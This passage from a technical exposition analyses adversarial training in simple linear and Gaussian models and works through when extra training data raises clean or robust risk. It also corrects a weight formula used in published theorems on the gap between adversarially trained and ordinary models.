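# Exact high-dimensional analysis of adversarial training, and when more training data hurts

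## What adversarial training minimises, and three meanings of "more data hurts"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with an altered photograph of a panda that looks unchanged to a person but that the network no longer labels a panda. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs. They searched for the smallest change that would flip a network's answer, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes chosen against a particular network,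 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst slightly changed version of each training input instead of the input itself. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, still counts it among the most effective defences, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of the clean images correctly.

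In a few simple models of adversarial training, the test error has an exact formula in terms of the number of samples, the dimension of the inputs and the strength of the attack. In some of these models, extra labelled data makes things worse, although one would expect it to help. "Worse" can mean several different things, and most of the confusion about these results comes from mixing them up.

### The training problem

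Write x for an input with d coordinates, y for its label, w for the model's parameters, and L(w; x, y) for the loss on one example. Ordinary training picks the w with the smallest average loss over n training pairs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average:

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

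For a fixed w, the adversary adds to each training input xᵢ the change δᵢ that raises the loss most, within a size limit ε. The outer minimisation then looks for the w that gives the lowest loss after those changes, which themselves depend on w. For neural networks the inner maximum has no closed form, and Mądry and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps. For linear models it has a closed form, which is a large part of why exact results exist for them.

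The meaning of the attack strength ε depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε, whereas under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the ℓ∞ adversary can shift every pixel by 0.25, a change of Euclidean length 7. The ℓ2 adversary can shift one pixel by 0.25, or all of them by about 0.009 each.

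### Two risks, two models and the gap between them

The standard risk of a model is its expected loss on fresh, unaltered inputs. The robust risk is its expected loss when the adversary gets to change each fresh input first:

standard risk:  R₀(w) = E[ L(w; x, y) ]

robust risk:  Rε(w) = E[ max { L(w; x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

The robust risk is never the smaller of the two, because the adversary can always choose δ = 0.

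*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares two models trained on the same n points, a robust model trained with the adversary and an ordinary model trained without it. It defines the cross generalization gap as the standard risk of the robust model minus that of the ordinary model, averaged over random draws of the training set. The gap measures how much adversarial training raises risk on clean inputs, and does not include robust risk.

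Bunzel's figures are related to this quantity but don't measure it exactly, because the best ordinary classifier may have a different architecture and training data. The average shortfall on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 drops from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points when the comparison is with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The comparison also does not vary the amount of data, so it gives the size of the gap but not whether the gap widens or narrows as n grows.

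The last definition is the robust optimum, the w that minimises the robust risk when the data distribution is fully known. As n grows with d fixed, the robust model tends to the robust optimum and the ordinary model tends to the minimiser of the standard risk, which is usually a different point. For example, *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) shows that in linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 adversary, the robust optimum points in the same direction as the true coefficients but is shorter. Even with unlimited data, the robust model's predictions on clean inputs are therefore too small in magnitude.

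### Three claims that sound alike

"More data hurts adversarial training" can mean that, as n grows, the robust model's standard risk rises, its gap to the ordinary model widens, or its robust risk rises, even though adversarial training is meant to reduce robust risk.

A widening gap is the mildest of these meanings, because both models can still improve. Suppose extra data lowers the robust model's standard risk from 3.0 to 2.5 and the ordinary model's from 2.0 to 1.1. The gap grows from 1.0 to 1.4 even though both risks fall. Someone who has already decided to use adversarial training has no reason to refuse that data.

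When the robust model's standard risk rises, the model performs worse on clean inputs, and this loss can be permanent. As the training set grows, the standard risk approaches that of the robust optimum, and nothing in the training problem keeps that value low. If a robust model trained on few samples has a lower standard risk than this limit, adding data must raise the risk at some point.

If the robust model converges to the robust optimum as n grows, its robust risk approaches the lowest value that any w can reach, so it cannot end higher than it started. More data can therefore raise robust risk only over some intermediate range of sample sizes, after which the risk must fall again. In contrast, more data can hurt standard risk and the gap all the way to infinite data.

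The two 2020 papers that made the subject known are about clean inputs, so neither implies that more data makes a model easier to attack. Chen and colleagues studied the gap in standard risk between robust and standard models. In two classification models, one of them a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, they proved that the gap is never negative, as one might expect, but that it does not always shrink as n grows or vanish in the limit. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, instead studied the robust model's own standard risk. They showed that, for a strong enough attack, this risk rises with every additional sample once n has passed some value.

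Earlier work had given good reason to expect that more data would help adversarial training, and both papers challenged that expectation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considered two spherical Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres at distance √d from the origin and noise of order d^(1/4) per coordinate. One labelled sample is enough to classify clean inputs with at most 1% error, but withstanding an ℓ∞ attack of size ε requires on the order of ε²√d samples, up to a logarithmic factor, for every learning algorithm. (Chen and colleagues and Min and colleagues both cite the requirement as order d, but the Gaussian theorem gives √d.) Schmidt and colleagues saw something similar in practice, when a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 fitted its training set even under attack and got about 87% of clean test images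 right, but only 47% of attacked ones.

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem concerns the number of samples needed for low robust error. It does not show that more data will restore the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The 2020 theorems concern what happens to clean error as samples are added. The two results are compatible, because the robust risk of a model can fall slowly with more samples while its standard risk rises.

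### What an attack costs a linear model

A linear model computes a score w·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. In classification the sign of the score gives the label, and in regression the score is the prediction. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, so the adversary only has to make w·δ as large or as negative as possible within the limit.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. Setting each δⱼ to ε times the sign of wⱼ shifts the score the most. Each coordinate then contributes ε|wⱼ|, so the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 limit, the score shifts the most when δ points along w at its full length ε. The shift is then ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. In both cases, the norm on w is the dual of the norm that limits δ.

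This removes the inner maximum. In classification with a loss that falls as y(w·x) grows, training against an ℓ∞ adversary is the same as replacing y(w·x) with y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ for every example. In regression with squared loss and an ℓ2 adversary, the loss on an example becomes (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)². Both problems are now ordinary minimisations over w, with a penalty on large weights built into the loss.

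In high dimension, an attack can shift a linear model's score by a large amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did the ℓ∞ calculation and tested the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%. To see roughly why, suppose all 784 weights have the same size m, and the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 28m. The ℓ∞ attack shifts it by 0.25 × 784m = 196m, or seven standard deviations, while an ℓ2 attack with the same ε shifts it by 7m, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

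The adversarial term resembles the penalties on large weights that statisticians add to a loss to prevent overfitting. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it is inside the loss, so with logistic loss its effect fades on examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, whereas an added penalty never goes away.

### A test error that rises with no adversary at all

More data can hurt even plain least squares, with no adversarial training involved. Interpreting the curves for robust models requires knowing what this simpler case looks like.

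In the textbook setting, d is fixed and n goes to infinity, so the errors due to limited data disappear. This setting doesn't suit models with about as many parameters as samples. The proportional limit covers these models by letting n and d grow together while the sample ratio n/d stays fixed. The errors due to limited data then remain, but the test error barely depends on which samples are drawn. For example, any two random draws of 5,000 samples in 10,000 dimensions give nearly the same test error. For least squares, random matrix theory gives the limiting values. For the adversarial versions, the analysis mostly relies on a comparison theorem for Gaussian problems.

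Take labels y = β·x + noise, with independent input coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 and noise of variance 1. Let s be the squared length of the true coefficient vector β (the strength of the signal), and write a for n/d. When several w fit the data equally well, take the shortest, which is also where gradient descent started from zero ends up. From the limits that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive, with the unavoidable noise of 1 added back, the standard risk is

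for a < 1:  1 + s(1 − a) + a/(1 − a)

for a > 1:  1 + 1/(a − 1)

| n/d | risk, signal s = 1 | risk, signal s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predict zero) | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The risk blows up at n = d. This is the interpolation threshold, the ratio of parameters to samples at which the model can first fit the training data exactly. A linear model has d parameters, so the ratio is 1. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains the peak as follows. With far fewer samples than dimensions, many different w fit the data exactly, including one with a small norm. At n = d only one w does, and it must fit the noise in every label. Just before the threshold, fitting the noise in each new label requires a large change in w. With d = 1,000 and n = 990, a new input has squared length of about 1,000,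 but only about 10 of that lies in directions the earlier inputs don't cover. The model needs a very large coefficient in those directions to fit the new label's noise. Beyond n = d an exact fit is impossible and the noise starts to average out.

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The term first described what happens as a model gets bigger with the data held fixed. Nakkiran held the model fixed and added samples, and with d = 1,000 his simulations followed the formula closely. The error in the s = 4 column has the full shape, falling from 5 to 4 before it climbs. When signal equals noise (s = 1), the error rises from the first samples, and the fit needs more than two samples per dimension to beat a model that always predicts zero.

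The peak also comes from fitting without a penalty more than from the data. Hastie and colleagues show that ridge regression, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖₂² to the least-squares loss, has lower risk than plain least squares at every n/d when the penalty is well tuned. A very large penalty pushes w to zero, so for s = 1 the tuned risk never exceeds 2, even where plain least squares has a risk of 10.

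An ℓ2 adversary also penalises a large norm of w, so near the threshold the robust model can do better than the ordinary model on clean inputs. Javanmard and colleagues find that when n/d is below 1, training against a small or moderate attack lowers the standard risk. At n/d = 10 that benefit is almost gone, and the standard risk soon rises as the attack gets stronger. The gap in standard risk (robust minus ordinary) therefore goes from negative to positive as data accumulate, and much of that change comes from the ordinary model's risk falling from its peak.

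## Gaussian mixture with a linear loss: the widening gap and the disputed double descent

The Gaussian classification model of Chen and colleagues has no peak like the one in least squares. The ordinarily trained classifier improves with every sample, and the robust classifier never has the lower standard risk. Anyone can recompute the test errors from a table of the normal distribution. Doing so confirms that more data can widen the gap, although the gap is half as large as Chen and colleagues state. It does not confirm the best-known claim of the follow-up paper by Min and colleagues, that under a medium-strength attack the standard risk falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. That claim relies on a formula for the trained weights that does not solve the training problem.

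### Two clouds and a linear loss

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the coordinates of the input are independent Gaussians with mean yμ and standard deviation σ, where μ > 0. The two classes are therefore centred on opposite sides of the origin. Each coordinate is a feature that gives some information about the label, and it gives more when μ/σ is larger. The theorems also allow each feature its own mean and standard deviation, but most of the behaviour already appears when all features have the same μ and σ.

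The loss on an example is −y(w·x). It is negative when the score w·x has the right sign, and it keeps falling as the score grows in that direction, without leveling off as logistic loss does. Doubling the weights of a good classifier makes its loss twice as negative, so without a limit the best weights would be infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict every weight to the range from −W to W.

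Because yx has mean μ in every coordinate, the standard risk of a model is −μ times the sum of its weights. In one dimension, this risk is −Wμ for a weight of W, 0 for a model that ignores its input, and +Wμ for a weight of −W, which has the wrong sign.

A problem with d features splits into d copies of a one-dimensional problem, because the loss is a sum over coordinates, the ℓ∞ adversary can change each coordinate independently by up to ε, and each weight is bounded separately. The sample ratio n/d therefore plays no part. There is also no interpolation threshold, so any rise in test error must have a different cause from the peak in least squares.

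For one coordinate, the training data matter only through u, the average of yx over the n training points. This average is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. Ordinary training minimises −uw, so it sets w to W when u is positive and to −W when u is negative. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, it picks the right sign with probability 69% after one sample, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. The ordinary model's standard risk therefore falls with every sample, towards −Wμ.

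### The theorem on the gap

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between the robust and the ordinary model is never negative, and that its behaviour depends on whether ε is above or below μ.

If ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every sample and never closes. They give its limit as 2Wμ per feature.

If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows and later shrinks to zero. It is certain to grow as long as

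n < (σ/μ)² · max{ 3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) }

and certain to shrink once

n ≥ (σ/μ)² · ( K + 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) )

where K is a constant that does not depend on the problem. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the first condition guarantees a growing gap up to n = 6 for ε = 0.5, up to about n = 18 for ε = 0.9 and up to about n = 36 for ε = 0.99. The rising stage can be as long as one likes, but the logarithm means that ε has to come extremely close to μ to make it long. Noise has a much larger effect. With σ = 20 instead of 2, every one of these numbers is a hundred times larger, and at ε = 0.9 the gap grows for at least the first 1,800 samples. (One sentence in the paper has the effect of ε the wrong way round, with an ε closer to μ shortening the rising stage. The formula and the plotted curves both show it lengthening.)

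Chen and colleagues point out that without knowing μ and σ, one cannot tell from the theorem when the rise will end. They conclude that more data will not always close the gap, and that closing it may require fundamentally new ideas.

When features have different means, the gap converges to the sum of 2Wμⱼ over all features whose mean μⱼ is below ε. One such feature is therefore enough to keep the gap from closing. The proof that the gap grows at every n requires ε to exceed all the means.

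### Three regimes for the standard risk

Min and colleagues used the same data, loss and adversary but studied the robust model's standard risk instead of the gap. Their theorem divides attacks into three regimes.

Under a weak attack, with ε below some fraction δ₁ of the smallest feature mean, the standard risk falls with every sample.

Under a medium attack, ε is below every feature mean but above some larger fraction δ₂ of the greatest mean. If all features also have the same ratio μ/σ, the risk falls, rises over an intermediate range of n, and then falls again, which is double descent in the number of samples. When all features are alike, the length of the rising stage goes to infinity as ε approaches μ.

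Under a strong attack, where ε is at least as large as every feature mean, each additional sample increases the risk once n passes some value.

The theorem proves that δ₁ and δ₂ exist but does not give their values. Min and colleagues also plot the curves for d = 1, μ = 1 and σ = 2. At ε = 0.5 the risk still falls throughout, and for larger ε below 1 the plots show a hump.

The medium regime attracted the most interest, and Min and colleagues call it probably the most interesting of the three. It is the only one in which more data hurts even though the attack is weaker than the signal.

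### The weight that solves the training problem

The whole theorem depends on which weight adversarial training selects for a given u. The definition settles this in a few lines.

In one coordinate, the ℓ∞ adversary can lower the average of y(w·x) by ε|w|. The robust training problem is therefore to find the w between −W and W that maximises

u w − ε|w|

For positive w this is (u − ε)w, a straight line with slope u − ε. For negative w it is a straight line with slope u + ε. Suppose u is positive. On the negative side the line climbs towards zero, so no negative weight can beat w = 0. On the positive side it climbs only if u is greater than ε, in which case the best weight is W. If u is less than ε, the line slopes downwards on both sides of zero, and the best weight is 0. The case of negative u is the mirror image. So

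w = W sign(u) if |u| > ε

w = 0 if |u| < ε

If |u| equals ε, every weight between 0 and W sign(u) is equally good, but this has probability zero for Gaussian data.

Min and colleagues use a different formula, which they take over from Lemma 10 of Chen and colleagues:

w = W sign( u − ε sign(u) )

The two formulas agree when |u| is greater than ε. When u lies between 0 and ε, the published formula gives −W, a weight with the opposite sign to the observed average. For example, when u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, a weight of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and a weight of 0 scores 0. The published formula gives a weight of −1, which scores −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4, the worst score of any weight in the allowed range.

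The published formula solves a different problem. An ordinary model is trained first and has weight W sign(u). The adversary then attacks that model, which moves the average from u to u − ε sign(u). A second ordinary model, trained on these altered inputs with no further attack, has the published weight. If the attack has pushed the average past zero, reversing the weight is the right response to those fixed inputs. In adversarial training, however, the adversary moves after the weight is chosen. If the weight is reversed, the adversary pushes the other way, and both the data and the attack raise the loss. The three-regime theorem is correct for one attack followed by retraining, but both papers define the robust model by the minimum over w of the worst-case loss.

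The limit of infinite data gives a second check. Suppose μ = W = 1 and ε = 1.2. Under the published formula, the weight tends to −1, which has a robust risk (worst-case test loss) of 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. But with unlimited data, a method that minimises the worst-case training loss cannot converge to −1, because a weight of zero is available and has a robust risk of 0.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) agrees with the direct solution. It derives the linear classifier with the lowest robust error for two Gaussian classes under an ℓ∞ attack. This classifier soft-thresholds the class mean, shrinking every feature mean towards zero by ε and setting any mean smaller than ε in magnitude to zero. Because it minimises the misclassification rate, its nonzero weights differ in size from those of the direct solution, but it drops the same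 features and reverses the sign of none.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) includes a finite-sample theorem for the linear loss itself. In one dimension, the theorem shows that the gap is Wμ with high probability when ε exceeds μ. This is half the limit that Chen and colleagues give, and it matches the gap implied by a weight of zero.

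Gradient descent gives the same result. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, calculated the average gradient descent step for this loss. With step size η, a step raises a negative weight by η(ε + μ) and changes a positive weight by η(μ − ε). When ε is greater than μ, positive weights fall and negative weights rise, so the weight oscillates around zero instead of moving towards −W.

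Hayes nevertheless repeats the three regimes in his introduction without questioning them. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) also describes the result without objection and notes that the linear loss conveniently gives the trained model a simple closed form. Min and colleagues kept the theorem in the version they presented at the 2021 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

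### The gap keeps its shape and halves

The correction changes the theorem on the gap very little. The robust and ordinary weights are equal whenever |u| is greater than ε, so the gap comes entirely from training sets for which u falls in the band between −ε and ε. Inside the band, the ordinary weight is W sign(u) and the robust weight is 0. The gap per feature is therefore

Wμ · [ P(0 < u < ε) − P(−ε < u < 0) ]

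In the published formula, the two weights in the band differ by 2W instead of the correct W, so the published gap is twice the true gap at every n. All of Chen and colleagues' results about the gap's sign and when it rises or falls still hold, and only its limits change. For ε above μ, the gap tends to Wμ per feature instead of 2Wμ, and for ε equal to μ, it tends to Wμ/2 instead of Wμ. For ε below μ, it still tends to zero.

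This expression also shows why the gap first rises. With very few samples, u is so noisy that it lands in the upper and lower halves of the band almost equally often. A positive u in the band makes the ordinary model better than the robust one and a negative u makes it worse, so the two effects nearly cancel. As n grows, u concentrates around μ and lands in the upper half more often than in the lower, so the gap widens. If μ is less than ε, u eventually stays inside the band. If μ is greater than ε, u eventually rises above the band and the gap closes. With μ = W = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap peaks at 0.39 with about 24 samples.

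Chen and colleagues also treat a Bernoulli version, in which each coordinate equals yθ with probability (1 + τ)/2 and −yθ with probability (1 − τ)/2. A coordinate carries no information about the label when τ is 0 and complete information when τ is 1. The average of yx is θτ, which replaces μ. The results are similar, but the gap now oscillates as n grows, so Chen and colleagues prove that it stays within a strip around a smoother curve and show the rise or fall for that curve.

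The gap oscillates because u can take only coarsely spaced values. In the plotted example, θ = W = 1 and ε = 0.2, and one curve has τ = 0.1. With seven samples, u can equal 1/7 or −1/7, both inside the band, and the gap is about 0.005. With eight samples, the only possible value inside the band is 0. When u = 0, both signs of the weight fit the data equally well, so the ordinary model does no better on average than a weight of zero, and the gap vanishes. With nine samples, u can equal ±1/9, and the gap returns to about 0.005. The halving applies here too, because the best weight depends only on u and ε.

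### The double descent disappears when every feature is stronger than the attack

The effect on the standard risk is larger. With the direct solution, the risk per feature is

−Wμ · [ P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε) ]

Suppose ε is less than μ. As n grows, u concentrates around μ, so the first probability rises towards 1 and the second falls towards 0. Both changes lower the standard risk, so it falls with every added sample and there is no medium regime.

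The risk falls even at ε = μ, where it should already be rising according to the theorem of Min and colleagues. At this value of ε, the first probability is always one half and the second shrinks, so the risk decreases to −Wμ/2.

The hump in the published curves comes from the reversed weights. For every u, the published weight equals twice the correct weight minus the ordinary weight, so the published risk is twice the correct robust risk on clean inputs minus the ordinary model's risk. When ε is close to μ, the robust model's risk falls slowly, while the ordinary model's risk falls quickly and then levels off. Subtracting the ordinary risk therefore makes the published risk rise temporarily. The table shows this for μ = W = d = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9.

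| n | ordinary model | robust model, published formula | robust model, direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.69 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.84 |

All entries are standard risks, so lower is better. Under the published formula, the risk rises between roughly 3 and 18 samples and does not return to its four-sample value until well after n = 16, whereas under the direct solution it never rises. Exact minimisation of the stated training loss cannot produce this rise, so the curves that Min and colleagues plot for this case presumably come from the closed-form weight rather than a numerical solution.

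In the direct solution, the robust model still learns more slowly than the ordinary one. After 400 samples, the ordinary model has practically reached the best possible risk of −1, while the robust model is at −0.84. It catches up slowly because the mean of u is only 0.1 above the threshold. A sample average with a standard deviation of 0.1 still falls below the threshold 16% of the time, and each time it does, the robust model discards a useful feature. So an attack slightly weaker than the signal slows learning, but more data still helps.

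### Mixed features bring the double descent back

The risk falls at every n only if all the feature means are above ε. Min and colleagues assume the same in the medium regime of their theorem. A dataset is likely to have some feature means above ε and others below it, and double descent in n can then occur with the correct weights.

Min and colleagues note in their conference paper that the risk is a sum of one curve per feature. The curve falls throughout for a strong feature, whose mean is above ε, but for a weak feature, whose mean is below ε, it falls briefly and then rises to zero. If the weak features lose their value before the strong ones have become reliable, the total risk can fall, rise and fall again.

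For example, take one feature with mean 1 and five features with mean 0.5, all with σ = 2, and set W = 1 and ε = 0.9. The risk of the robust model is

| n | strong feature | five weak features | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.80 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −0.66 | −1.17 |
| 16 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −1.10 |
| 100 | −0.69 | −0.06 | −0.75 |
| 400 | −0.84 | −0.00 | −0.84 |

With unlimited data the total tends to −1, which reverses most, but not all, of the worsening since n = 4. On clean inputs, the robust model trained on four samples is therefore better on average than the one trained on infinitely many.

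Double descent in the number of samples can therefore occur under this loss, but for a different reason and under different conditions than those in the published theorem. It requires a mixture of features and an attack strong enough to make at least one of them useless.

### Why the risk rises when the attack is stronger than the signal

The strong regime survives the correction. When ε is greater than μ, both probabilities in the risk formula shrink to zero as n grows. At first the chance of a weight with the wrong sign shrinks faster, so the risk falls. Later the chance of a weight with the right sign shrinks too, and the risk rises towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the turning point at

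n = σ²/(2εμ) · ln( (ε + μ)/(ε − μ) )

For μ = 1 and σ = 2, this is almost exactly four samples when ε = 1.2 and about one when ε = 2. The next table shows the case ε = 1.2, with W = d = 1.

| n | chance of a nonzero weight | standard risk, published formula | standard risk, direct solution | robust risk, direct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 43% | −0.13 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
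| 16 | 34% | 0.27 | −0.34 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 2% | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

With plenty of data, the robust model in the published version ends up with its weight reversed and a standard risk of +1, so it gets most inputs wrong. In the direct solution, its weight and standard risk both end up at zero.

The last column of the table shows why adversarial training leads to this result. The robust risk falls throughout, from 0.39 to 0.005, while the standard risk gets worse. If the adversary can move a feature further than the distance from its mean to zero, any nonzero weight on that feature has a positive expected loss under attack, so the robust optimum gives it zero weight. With little data, u often exceeds ε by chance, and the model keeps the feature, which helps on clean inputs but hurts under attack. More data makes this less likely, so the model gets closer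 to the robust optimum and does worse on clean inputs.

In this model, more data never raises the robust risk at any attack strength. When ε is below μ, a larger n makes a correct weight more likely and a wrong one less likely, and both lower the robust risk. When ε is above μ, every nonzero weight is harmful under attack, and nonzero weights become rarer as n grows.

Min and colleagues explain the harm differently in the conference version. They argue that more data help by making the training loss a better approximation of the true risk, but hurt by giving the adversary more data to corrupt. In their account, small perturbations favour the first effect and large ones the second, and in the medium regime the harmful effect temporarily prevails. They offer this explanation as intuition, and the underlying trade-off between dataset size and adversary power as a hypothesis.

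The formula for the training problem does not support it. The adversary can alter every training point, but it can move each by at most ε, so the average of yx moves by at most ε at every n. More data therefore do not increase the adversary's influence on the trained weight. Only the random error in u depends on n. It shrinks like 1/√n, and in the strong regime this error kept the feature in use. The better approximation of the true risk, which Min and colleagues describe as a good effect, therefore also causes the harm, because training approximates the robust risk.

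The strong regime's practical importance is less clear. Min and colleagues write that they include it mainly for completeness, since real attacks do not usually exceed the signal. Without the medium regime, their theorem has no case of harm from an attack weaker than every feature. They also cite other researchers' experiments on handwritten digits, where standard error was non-monotonic at reasonable attack strengths. A mix of strong and weak features could produce this pattern, since an attack that is small compared with an image's strongest features may still be larger than many of the weak ones. Dobriban and colleagues note that their soft-thresholded classifier does not use such weakly correlated features.

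When an attack overwhelms all the features, collecting more data does not help robustness. In a two-valued model much like the Bernoulli one, Schmidt and colleagues found that once ε is well above the signal, no linear classifier reaches a small robust classification error, however many samples it is trained on. A weight of zero is then a reasonable solution to the training problem, although the resulting classifier is useless.

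### A rising linear loss and the number of mistakes

The linear loss depends on the size of the weights as well as their signs, so with many features it can rise a great deal before the classifier makes more mistakes. In one dimension, the loss and the error rate rise together, because a classifier with a weight of zero does no better than chance.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, all with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and again ε = 1.2. After four samples, about 421 weights equal W, 14 equal −W and the rest are zero. The average score of a clean input from the positive class is almost ten standard deviations above zero, so misclassification is practically impossible. After 100 samples, about 159 nonzero weights remain, nearly all positive, and the average score is still more than six standard deviations above zero, although the standard risk per feature has risen from −0.41 to −0.16. After 400 samples,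 about 23 nonzero weights remain and the model misclassifies roughly 1% of clean inputs. The error reaches about 32% only around n = 900, when one or two nonzero weights are left on average. More data eventually ruin this classifier, but most of the increase in the linear loss happens while it still makes almost no mistakes.

Hayes found an even wider separation with gradient descent. When ε exceeds μ, the weight keeps oscillating around zero, but its steps up from negative values are longer than its steps down from positive ones, so it is negative only a fraction (ε − μ)/(2ε) of the time. This fraction is one sixth at ε = 1.5μ and still slightly less than half at ε = 20μ. Classification depends only on the weight's sign, which is therefore probably right if training stops at a random step, even though the weight is tiny.

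In Hayes's one-dimensional experiment, with μ = σ = 1, test accuracy was 84.12% without an adversary and 84.06% at ε = 20; the best possible accuracy was 84.13%. With 100 features and attacks of 1.5, 2 and 4 times μ, the classifier reached perfect test accuracy after about ten passes through the data. With an attack of 10 times μ, average accuracy was still between 80% and 90%. These models had weights close to the step size of 0.001, so their linear loss was near zero, as the direct solution predicts for a large training set, but they classified clean inputs almost as well as an ordinary model.

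This result depends on stopping gradient descent before it fully converges, and on the classifier ignoring the size of the score. It does not carry over to images. Hayes trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 127/255 and 255/255, and its test accuracy never rose above the 10% that random guessing achieves. He argues for caution in drawing conclusions about real datasets from linear classifiers on Gaussian data. His experiments do not contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which concerns the linear loss and not accuracy, but they show that a widening gap in that loss can be a poor guide to the number of errors.

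Hayes points out in an appendix that gradient descent on the linear loss also fails to learn a threshold when the classes are balanced, because the average gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. This matters when, for example, both class means are positive, since a good classifier then needs a nonzero threshold. Gradient descent does learn the threshold with the hinge loss, which stops decreasing once the model classifies an example correctly by a sufficient margin.

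Chen et al. and Min et al. chose the linear loss because it lets the training problem be solved by hand. But it also forces each weight to be either at its limit or zero, and each feature is kept or dropped regardless of the others. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analysed the same kind of Gaussian mixture with other losses, letting n and d grow in proportion, and found that standard and robust accuracy can then behave very differently.

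## Small models with other losses: step-function classifiers, thresholds, support vector machines and one-variable regression

These results could be due to the linear loss, so Min and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tried other losses in models with one or two dimensions, one of which has an exact solution. In all of these models, extra data raises the clean test loss once the attack is strong enough. But a higher loss does not always mean more mistakes, and the explanation that both papers give for the regression results does not hold up.

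### The Manhattan model

Min and colleagues designed the Manhattan model to study the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate. They call the model highly simplified and do not expect it to describe real problems.

The data are 2N points in the plane, arranged in N columns at horizontal positions 1 to N. Each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, with μ below 1/4. Each training or test example is drawn at random from these 2N points. The classifier labels everything positive above a boundary whose height can change in steps from left to right. The adversary can move a point by up to ε in each direction. Because ε is at most 1/2, the regions that points in neighbouring columns can reach do not overlap, so each column is a separate problem.

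Among boundaries that make the same number of training errors, the training rule picks the one with the smallest norm, which is the area between the boundary and the horizontal axis. Without any data, this boundary is flat at height 0, so it runs between the two points in every column and classifies every point correctly.

Now suppose the training set includes the positive point of some column. The adversary can lower this point to μ − ε, so the boundary has to be at or below that height to keep the label right. What happens next depends on ε:

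- If ε is at most μ, the flat boundary is already low enough and stays where it is.
- If ε is between μ and 2μ, the boundary drops to −(ε − μ). This is still above the negative point at −μ, so both points keep their correct labels.
- If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary drops below the negative point, which now gets the wrong label.

For example, with μ = 0.2, an attack of 0.3 moves the boundary to −0.1, which is harmless, but an attack of 0.45 moves it to −0.25. A negative training point pushes the boundary up in the same way. If both points of a column are in the training set and ε exceeds μ, no boundary can protect both, so the trained boundary protects whichever appears more often.

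For ε above 2μ, exactly one of the two points is therefore wrong in every column that the training set has touched, and neither is wrong in the others. A given column is still untouched after n samples with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, so

standard risk = ½ [ 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ]

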